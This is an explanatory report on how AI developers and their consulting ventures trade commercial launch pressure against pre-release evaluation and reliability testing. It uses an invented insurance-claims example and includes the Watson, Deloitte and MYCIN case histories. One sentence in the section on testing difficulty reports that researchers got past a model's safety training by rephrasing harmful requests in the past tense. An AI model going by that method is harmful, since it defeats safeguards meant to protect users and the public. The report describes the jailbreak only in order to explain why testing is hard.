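# How AI developers balance commercial deployment pressure against pre-release evaluation and reliability work

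## How an AI product gets released

Companies that build products with artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to stop testing and release them. Another week of testing may reveal more faults, but it also delays revenue, a client's project or the response to a competitor. Ordinary software companies face the same choice, but AI makes it harder because a system's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody can tell just by inspecting it what it will do.

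An AI *model* is a trained network that turns an input into an output. A *product*, or system, also includes the software around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A *developer* is a company that trains a model or builds a product on one. *Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Few companies do this because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most developers build on a model that another company trained, often for a *client*, an organisation that pays for a system to use in its own work.

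In an invented example, an insurer wants an assistant that reads incoming claims, checks each one against the customer's policy, and either proposes a payout or hands the claim to a person. The insurer hires a software firm of thirty people, which pays a frontier developer for access to a model. Under the contract, the assistant is due to launch in twelve weeks.

### From trained model to product in use

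| Step | At a frontier developer | At a firm that builds on another company's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Researchers and data workers collect data and train the model | Usually none; at most some extra training of the rented model |
| Evaluation | Research and safety teams test the model, sometimes with outside testers | Engineers test the product on the client's kind of work |
| Adaptation | Product teams build an app or a paid connection for other companies' software | Engineers write instructions and connect the client's data and tools |
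| Acceptance | The company's own managers approve the release | The client runs an acceptance test |
| Release | The company opens access to customers or the public | The firm and the client switch the system on |
| Monitoring | Staff watch use across all customers | The firm and the client watch one workplace |
| Update | The company trains and releases a new version | The firm adjusts its product, and retests when the model underneath changes |

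Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. *Evaluation*, which means planned testing with a stated scoring method, therefore begins long before there is a product to sell. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes evaluation throughout development, partly to catch *regressions*, cases where a new version does worse on something that used to work. The safety check comes last in its sequence, so delays in the earlier stages could leave less time for it.

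Frontier developers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Many publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer continues training or releases it. *Outside testers* from government institutes, research groups or private firms sometimes examine the model too.

The software firm starts from the finished model. Its engineers, who at some suppliers work in the client's offices, write the instructions the model receives with every claim, connect the policy database, and add filters against forbidden outputs. They also need people who know the work. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes domain experts as well as data scientists among those who set out a system's requirements and gather its data. At an insurer, those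 experts are experienced claims handlers, who still have their usual claims to handle.

The frontier developer's test results do not simply carry over to the assistant. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. Any change of prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. The firm therefore evaluates again, this time on insurance claims. The insurer then runs its *acceptance test*, which the system must pass before the insurer agrees to use it. A frontier developer with millions of users has no single client to sign off, so its managers decide whether to release, ideally against *release criteria*, which are conditions they set in advance.

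In a *staged release*, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first. If something goes wrong, the developer can restore the old version, which is called a *rollback*. A developer cannot roll back a model that anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies.

AI systems have to be monitored after release because pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six kinds. These cover whether the system still does its job, whether the infrastructure keeps working, how people understand and use the outputs, whether attackers can exploit the system, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on society.

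An updated product goes through most of these steps again, and the timetable may be rigid. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a technology company whose coding model serves more than 100,000 of its own programmers. The company's full post-training runs need so much computing power that they follow scheduled cycles, and competing objectives share a limited data budget. A fault that only retraining can fix would presumably wait for the next cycle. The insurer's supplier can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, but it does not control the underlying model. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that vendors release new versions quickly and that the companies using them have to check each change against their own policies.

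### Quality, reliability and safety

*Quality* is whether the product works, for example whether an insurance assistant reads a claim correctly and proposes the right payout. *Reliability* is whether it keeps working over time and under real conditions of use. *Safety* is whether it could do harm, for instance by sending one customer's medical file to another. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses definitions from international standards, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions, and a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. For the most capable models, safety also covers what a malicious user could do with them.

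Engineers distinguish a *fault*, a defect in the system, from a *failure*, an instance of the system doing the wrong thing. A fault can exist for months without causing a failure if the claim that triggers it is rare. "The assistant is reliable" therefore means little until someone has written down what counts as a failure, which users and claims the statement covers, and what the evidence is. Pan and colleagues ask for all three, and they consider a system to be behaving reliably when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

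An AI system can have a high average score and still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They gave each agent every task five times and scored its consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. The agent's overall consistency is the average of these scores. They also measured how well agents handled rephrased instructions and broken tools, and whether the agents' stated confidence matched their results.

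Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. The evidence is narrow, covering two sets of tasks with one agent design for each, but the gap matters for anyone who treats an accuracy score as enough reason to launch. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded safety from their overall score because an average can hide rare catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

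The reliability a product needs depends on who acts on its output. If the insurer's assistant is right on 90% of claims and a handler checks every proposal, it may still save time. If it pays out by itself and receives 300 claims a day, it makes about thirty wrong decisions daily. The required reliability also depends on whether the errors are predictable. If they all involve handwritten forms, the insurer can route those forms to people, but if they occur at random, somebody has to check every claim.

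A single deadline limits quality, reliability and safety testing together, because all three need a nearly finished product and the same few engineers. Suppose the software firm planned seven weeks of building and five of testing, and the insurer opens its policy database two weeks late. The launch date doesn't move, so five weeks of testing become three. The firm runs quality tests first, since there is little point in measuring how consistently an assistant performs if it misreads claims. Reliability tests need repetition and elapsed time. Engineers can speed up part of this by sending claims at a high rate or feeding in damaged data, but they cannot observe in August how the assistant handles real January claims. During a privacy test in the last week, the assistant quotes from the wrong customer's file. Engineers change its instructions to fix the problem, so the quality results no longer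 describe the product that the insurer will get.

The cuts are probably uneven. An assistant that misreads claims embarrasses its developers at the first demonstration, but a missing reliability or safety test does not show. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, claiming that developers under launch pressure design evaluations to confirm readiness when they should be looking for failures. The paper infers this from commercial incentives and does not measure how often it happens.

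### Why AI systems are harder to test

Testers of ordinary software can often supply a known input and compare the output with a known right answer. Both steps are difficult with a language model.

Users can type anything into an AI product. An insurance claimant may write "the kitchen flooded" about a burst pipe, when the policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) notes that models are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures so sparse, that developers often need to test millions of inputs to be confident in a model. Rephrasing can also get past a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers doing this by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

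The same input can also produce different outputs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test may pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system, so the engineer has to work out whether the cause is a fault or chance. One developer quoted in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) found unit tests, which are small automatic checks, ineffective for this reason. Turning off the deliberate randomness helps only partly. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied, which they attributed to causes such as rounding and server load. A single test has a 98% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one run in fifty. Agents are even harder to test because a misunderstanding at the start of a task may become visible only dozens of steps later.

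Language models are also hard to test because their requirements are often vague. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, observes that these requirements often stop at words such as "helpful" or "harmless". Two good summaries of the same insurance claim may not share a sentence, so comparing outputs with a stored correct answer is of little use. *Metamorphic testing* avoids part of this problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, changing the claimant's surname should leave the proposed payout unchanged. This check can expose unfair treatment, though both payouts may still be wrong. Safety is less well specified than most requirements. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, much research assumes that people know unsafe behaviour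 when they see it.

Without a complete specification, it is also unclear when a team has tested enough. Programmers of ordinary software can measure what share of their code the tests have run. Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents, so each project relies on its own judgement. They cite a count of tests in open-source agent projects, in which only 7–8% concerned security, performance, privacy or similar requirements.

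Finally, a change that improves one behaviour can damage another. A model's learning is spread across billions of numerical weights, and no separate set of them controls tone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. If the insurer asks for a friendlier assistant in week ten, the firm will probably change the instructions rather than retrain the model, so those figures do not apply directly. Skipping the retest would still be rash, because the change may affect more than tone.

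### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious pressure to release on time comes from contract dates. The software firm must deliver a working assistant to the insurer in week twelve and pays a penalty for every week after that. Competitors' launches add pressure too, and a rival insurer has just put a similar assistant on its website. The firm's investors want to see a large client using the product before they invest more. The insurer's chief executive has announced the launch date at the annual meeting, so a delay would be public.

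Published accounts focus mostly on competition and investment. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) lists incentives to deploy fast, secure funding, keep a lead and move first, and argues that ethical concerns can lose influence without anyone rejecting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that severe harm was likely.

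Most of this is argument and expert opinion, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

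The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players took the unsafe option about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The result is consistent with the worry about competitors' launches, but it comes from people playing a short game that involved no customers, lawyers or risk to reputation.

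*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition may lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation, but points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, an insurer choosing between two AI assistants may well prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes, if it can tell which one that is.

### Too early and too late

Releasing late costs money in ways that are easy to count. The software firm pays its penalty and keeps its engineers on a project that earns nothing. The insurer keeps processing claims the old way, which also produces errors. Delay also postpones what the developer can learn only from real use, and Rao and colleagues stress that these findings help improve design and tests. Past some point, the firm may learn less from another week of laboratory testing than from a cautious week with a few real claims.

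The consequences of releasing early are harder to budget for than a week's delay, which has a price written in the contract. They include wrong payouts, repairs to a system that people already depend on, legal claims, and handlers who stop trusting the assistant and quietly redo its work. Some of the harm also affects people who had no part in the decision. A wrongly refused claim hurts the claimant first, and may never cost the insurer or its supplier anything unless the claimant complains.

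## How companies organise AI work for clients

The invented insurer hired a small software firm under a contract with a fixed launch date. Other clients buy AI systems in other ways, and the arrangement largely determines who can ask for two more weeks of testing and who pays for them.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a research group gets something working in the laboratory and hands it to a product team. The two may belong to one company or to different organisations, as when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system for the computer maker Digital around 1980. Researchers mostly test whether an idea works, while the product team has to find out whether it works for customers, often by a launch date that managers chose before the research had finished.

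Frontier developers also have applied teams, which help clients' engineers build on the developer's models. The clients' engineers still write most of the system. An engineer on such a team at OpenAI described spending weeks hosting outside developers, finding out what goes wrong in their projects, and reporting the problems to the company's researchers and product teams.

A *forward deployed engineer* works for the supplier but writes the system inside the client's organisation. The role began at Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose government and intelligence clients had sensitive data and often could not specify what they needed. TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* dates the role to the early to mid-2010s, while Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, which carries an analysis by the financial magazine Barron's, dates it to two decades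 ago. Until 2016 Palantir had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz's *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025). Barron's counted about 800 at OpenAI and Anthropic together in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous year. Neither company publishes a figure, so Barron's used LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions.

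Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte are the fourth option. In principle they can recommend any developer's model, but they are becoming less independent. Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 forward deployed engineers by the end of 2027, and the first groups include staff from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey.

Suppliers rarely publish their client contracts, so the table below is inferred from who employs the engineers and who signs the contract. Individual projects will differ.

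| Arrangement | Who usually sets the date | Who usually writes the acceptance test | Who pays for more testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research group and product team | The product team's managers | The product team | The developer |
| Applied team | The client | The client's engineers, with the developer's advice | Mostly the client, whose engineers do the work |
| Forward deployed engineers | Client and supplier, in the contract | Client and supplier together | Depends on the contract |
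| Independent consultancy | Client and consultancy, in the contract | The client, often from the consultancy's draft | Depends on the contract |

Some projects combine embedded engineering teams with products supplied to many clients. TechTarget describes Anthropic's applied staff and forward deployed engineers working with FIS, which supplies technology to banks, on an agent for money-laundering investigations. FIS can spread the cost across its own clients, including banks that could not afford an embedded team. Those banks would be accepting a system that Anthropic and FIS had designed and tested.

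### An engagement at the OpenAI Deployment Company

On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), a separate business for this work. OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of initial investment and a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators, including Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. OpenAI kept majority ownership and control, and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase took the total number of these staff into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

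OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with identifying where AI could create the most value. At the insurer, the engineers might spend this stage sitting beside claims handlers and learn that a fifth of claims arrive as photographs of handwritten forms.

The engineers then choose a few workflows with the client's leadership and operating staff. The insurer might pick water damage, where claims are frequent and fairly small, and leave out personal injury. This is the best moment to write the acceptance test, because nobody yet knows what the system will be good at. If the insurer waits until the assistant is built, both sides will be tempted to set the pass mark near its actual score.

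Next, the engineers design, build, test and deploy the system inside the client's organisation. Designing it includes deciding what the assistant may do alone and when it must call a handler. They build it by connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools, controls and business processes. They could test it by running it on last year's water-damage claims and comparing its proposals with what the handlers paid. Handlers make mistakes too, so an experienced person would have to judge the cases where the two differ. The engineers then deploy the assistant for daily use.

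In its account, OpenAI does not say how long these steps take, who writes the test, or who decides that the system has passed. According to Zhao Ying's Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal programme of forward deployed engineers, has said that a team usually has one to five of these engineers and that engagements last from months to years.

OpenAI also wants DeployCo's engineers to build for future models, so that a client's system improves with each new model. The contract therefore needs to cover the cost of rerunning the insurer's acceptance test each time.

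DeployCo's investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5%, and their profits are capped, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). OpenAI's announcement did not mention these terms. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, described the commitment as 17.5% a year over five years. If that compounds, a $4 billion investment would have to grow to about $9 billion. The guarantee gives OpenAI a strong reason to turn projects into revenue quickly, though neither outlet links it to any shortened test.

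### Anthropic's venture

A week before DeployCo's launch, Anthropic announced its own services company with the investment bank Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Private equity firms buy companies and try to make them more valuable, so they bring potential clients as well as money. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) identifies the intended clients as mid-sized organisations (community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems) that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. Large consultancies still lead Anthropic's work with the biggest companies.

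The engagement starts much like OpenAI's, with a small team that looks for where Anthropic's model Claude could help most. In Anthropic's example of a network of medical practices, engineers talk with clinicians and IT staff, learn where they lose time during a shift, and build tools for tasks such as documentation and medical coding. Anthropic's own applied engineers work alongside the new company's team. The announcement contains nothing about testing, though it gives few details about method in general.

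The two ventures differ more in ownership. OpenAI owns most of DeployCo, while Anthropic's venture is a standalone entity with Anthropic engineers embedded in its team, according to a joint press release from Anthropic (2026) and its partners. During the negotiations, Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering investors preferred equity, which pays them first and limits their losses, while Anthropic was offering ordinary shares without those protections.

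Anthropic's venture launched in July under the name Ode. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes a $1.5 billion business that uses Claude where it can and rival models where it cannot. If Claude fails a client's acceptance test, Ode's engineers can therefore, at least in principle, try another developer's model. OpenAI's description of DeployCo mentions only OpenAI's models. Ode has about 160 engineers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Parekh (2026). A similar European consultancy may follow, with hubs in London and Berlin, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

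### Who pays for two more weeks

Suppose four engineers are building the insurer's assistant and together cost the software firm $20,000 a week, or $240,000 over twelve weeks. In week eleven, the engineers ask for two extra weeks of testing, which would cost another $40,000. What happens next depends on the contract.

| Contract | Effect of two extra weeks on the software firm | Effect on the insurer |
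| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed price of $300,000, with a penalty of $10,000 for each late week | Loses $60,000, its entire profit | Receives $20,000 in penalties |
| Payment by the hour, which comes to $25,000 a week | Gains $10,000 | Pays $50,000 more |
| $5 for each claim the assistant settles correctly, for one year from the planned launch date | Loses $52,000, unless the testing improves results | Pays $12,000 less in fees for the two lost weeks |

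In all three cases the insurer also waits two weeks longer for the assistant.

Under the fixed price, the firm's employees know the most about the assistant's faults, but the firm also loses the most by disclosing them. The insurer can counter this by withholding part of the price until the assistant passes a test that the insurer wrote. Hourly payment gives the firm a reason to prolong testing instead of cutting it short. The pressure to stop early then falls on the insurer's project manager, who has to request another $50,000 to continue and may decide instead that the assistant looks fine.

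Payment by results only partly aligns the firm's interests with the client's. Assume the assistant handles 1,500 claims a week and settles 80% correctly, and the firm is paid $5 for each correct one. The firm then earns $6,000 a week, or $312,000 a year, and makes a profit of $72,000. Two weeks of extra testing cost $40,000 in wages and $12,000 in lost fees. To recover that $52,000 over the remaining 50 weeks, the firm needs another $1,040 a week, so the assistant would have to settle 208 more claims correctly each week, raising its share from 80% to about 94%. A smaller improvement might be worth a great deal to the insurer and its customers, but the firm would lose money on it.

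Somebody also has to decide what counts as a correctly handled claim. If every claim counts as correct unless the customer complains, the firm earns $5 for a wrongly refused claim when the customer gives up. A results-based contract therefore needs a more careful acceptance test than the other two, and regular checks of a sample of settled claims.

Private equity firms and AI developers are still working out how their new ventures should charge clients, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

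### Watson at MD Anderson

In June 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center signed a contract with IBM for the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was to use IBM's Watson technology to combine patient records with medical literature, so that cancer doctors elsewhere could offer care as good as MD Anderson's. The university's later audit, *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*, put the project's cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson.

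Many of the auditors' findings concerned purchasing. The trade magazine CIO reported that the university had extended the IBM contract twelve times and spent almost all the money without board approval. The project began with one disease, myelodysplastic syndrome, then added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years after that. According to McCallion (2017), in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, the project bypassed the university's normal rules for developing IT systems because its leader did not consider it an IT project.

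The university paid its contractors whether or not they had completed the work in the original contract. Its chancellor, William McRaven, accepted this finding but replied that research goals shift, often making the original deliverables irrelevant. He added that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. An acceptance test cannot work when nobody can say which version of the requirements the system has to meet.

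In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new one. The hospital had run its internal pilots on records from the old system, so they could not show how the advisor would handle the records that doctors now used.

It is much harder to say whether anyone tested the medical advice badly. The auditors stated that their results were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or functional capabilities. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a reply in which IBM cited 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support, and McCallion quotes IBM's view that the hospital likely could have deployed the system. But IBM's agreement with the university described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited its use in treating patients. The audit is good evidence of failed procurement and a broken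 data connection, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of Watson's cancer advice.

### Deloitte's refund

The second case involves a faulty report that consultants prepared partly with AI. It is useful because much of the correspondence is public. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

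Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaint that it cited works that did not exist. Correspondence that DEWR released shows that these included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed they were not real. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

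Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. DEWR had agreed to one use of AI, analysing software code with a ChatGPT-based tool that ran in the department's computing environment. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the in-house tool's output and corrected some errors but missed others.

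This was mainly a failure of testing, in that nobody looked up every source. Deloitte had used the AI for what seemed to be clerical work at the end of the project, when people are least inclined to start a new round of checks. Its account of the review also changed. The September letter said that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and company policy, but in an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

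DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them. It also noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on informing clients about AI use.

The contract protected the client better than MD Anderson's did. Its final instalment, A$97,587.11, depended on a report of professional quality, which gave DEWR grounds to demand the money back. Deloitte refunded it, about 22% of the contract's original value. But the department had already paid, and it used the clause only after an outsider had read the footnotes. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. It supplied a corrected report in September, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

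### For and against embedding engineers

An engineer who sits among the claims handlers can build tests from the work they do. Ethan Barnes, who heads engineering at a company that sells AI agents, told TechTarget that embedded engineers uncover undocumented processes, manual workarounds and unusual cases. A handler may know, for example, that one plumbing chain always puts the invoice date where the date of the leak should go. No general benchmark contains that, and the claims department may never have written it down.

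OpenAI's main example is the bank Morgan Stanley. In *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, OpenAI credits a strong evaluation framework for the success of the bank's internal chatbot, which over 98% of its adviser teams use. OpenAI told The Edge Singapore that the bank had invested in evaluations, controls and advisers' trust before expanding the rollout. The 98% figure is encouraging, since advisers would probably drop a tool that kept misleading them, but it measures adoption rather than how often the chatbot is wrong. According to ZenML, OpenAI's embedded team calls its method "eval-driven development" and surrounds the model with code that follows fixed rules.

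Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer joined them. The engineer proposed a design in which some AI agents check the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao's summary. This is a large improvement, though the tool was still wrong one time in five.

Embedded engineers can also report problems to people who can fix them. If the insurer's assistant keeps misreading handwriting, a frontier developer's engineers can tell the people who train the model. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning what engineers learn from customers into finished software and repeatable patterns. Palantir similarly used the role to find features that it then built into its general products.

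The supplier's engineers often end up grading their own work. They help choose the task, build the system and write the tests, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. If they wrongly believe the policy covers slow leaks, the assistant will pay for them and the test will mark the payment as correct. An extra AI agent that checks the first may well make the same mistake. The engineers are also under pressure from the project deadline and their employer's wish to win the next contract.

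Ownership can also weaken the client's check on a system. BBVA, the source of the credit-risk figures, is a founding partner of DeployCo. DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and OpenAI presents this network as a source of experience and reach. An acceptance test is only useful if the client is free to reject the system, and a manager at one of those businesses might hesitate to do so when the company's owner has invested in the supplier. No published case shows this happening.

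Maintenance is the other difficulty. A system heavily customised for one insurer's forms and databases is hard for anyone else to repair once its builders have moved to another client. Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, told Barron's that the developers were building "land-grab vehicles, and the land is operational dependency". TechTarget recommends that clients use the supplier's engineers for difficult early projects while building up their own staff, and make knowledge transfer a formal requirement. For the insurer, that should include the test claims, the agreed answers and the software that runs the tests. Without these, it would have to rely on the supplier's own assessment of the next version.

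## Acceptance tests of the first AI products

The first AI products that organisations had to accept or reject were *expert systems*, programs that applied if-then rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. The builders of two of them published detailed accounts of their tests. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Evaluators rated its advice at least as highly as specialists' advice, but doctors never used it routinely. R1, better known as XCON, came from Carnegie Mellon University and worked out how to assemble the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation had sold. It passed its test and went into Digital's factories, where it made many more mistakes than staff there had expected.

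### Rules taken from specialists

*R1* (1980), a technical report by McDermott, who led the system's development, translates some of the system's rules into English. One rule applies when the program is assigning power supplies. If a module is already in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has space for the module's power supply, and a supply is available, the program puts the supply in that space. A more specific rule covers one kind of module that also needs a regulator.

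R1 kept a list of facts about the customer's order and the partly assembled computer. At each step it found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, applied one and updated the list. If one matching rule used all the facts that another did and more, R1 applied the more specific rule. A typical order took about a thousand steps.

MYCIN worked backwards from the organisms that might be causing an infection. It looked for rules that could support each possibility and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. It had about 450 rules, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project.

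Anyone can read a rule, unlike the numerical weights of a language model, but reading the rules one at a time does not show how hundreds of them will combine on a new case. The specialists also couldn't recite everything they knew. McDermott found that much of the knowledge about assembling Digital's computers was not written down, and he got a lot of it by showing experts R1's mistakes and asking what the program should have done. Adding a rule to fix one case could spoil another that had worked. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, therefore recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after each round of changes.

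### MYCIN's first two studies

In MYCIN's first formal study, five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford reviewed its advice on 15 patients and approved of just under 75% of it. The team improved the rules and ran a second study in the mid-1970s, in which ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, reviewed its advice on another 15 patients. Approval was again about 75%. This disappointed the team, who wanted most specialists to approve of the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used the program on patients.

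Neither study could show whether 75% was a poor result, because nobody had measured how often specialists approved of each other's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter. One objected that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was. In the first study, the reviewers were the developers' colleagues at Stanford, and they had to form an impression of each patient from a printout of MYCIN's questions and the answers. The second study supplied the patients' charts instead, but the forms took so much work to fill out that some specialists needed more than a year to return them.

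An insurer would make the same mistake if it demanded 90% accuracy from a claims assistant without checking how often its experienced handlers agree with one another.

### Ten cases of meningitis

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), fixed most of these problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.

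Five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, all at Stanford, prescribed treatment from the same summaries. They could consult any reference book and had no time limit. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a ninth human prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a program. An evaluator could class a prescription as equivalent to his own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the first two classes counted as acceptable.

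| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where at least five of the eight evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
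| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This is good evidence that MYCIN's advice was about as good as the Stanford specialists', but weak evidence that it was better, because MYCIN led the top specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and all 80 concerned the same ten patients. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well, but the student's 30% must have contributed a good deal to that result.

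The table also shows that the specialists' ranking depends on how success is measured. The faculty specialist with the lowest rating from the evaluators never missed a treatable infection, while the specialist with the highest rating missed one. The MYCIN team had considered judging the program by patient outcomes, but some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong one. They used expert opinion instead, and accepted that MYCIN would count as correct whenever it agreed with mistaken experts.

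Expert opinion was an inconsistent standard for judging MYCIN. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a later analysis in which two randomly chosen evaluators disagreed about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten. When the analysts scored the evaluators' own prescriptions the same way, the average was about 70%, and half of the evaluators did better than MYCIN. The team concluded that its original 90% target had probably been unrealistic.

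Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They did not think they could ask more of the evaluators, who each had to work through ten complicated cases and rate a hundred prescriptions. They also chose hard cases on purpose, so 65% is not an estimate of how MYCIN would have done with typical patients.

### Why doctors did not use it

The team stopped developing MYCIN's medical rules in 1978, the year before the good result was published. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the team's book, they could have tried MYCIN in a hospital with fairly little extra work but knew doctors were likely to reject it.

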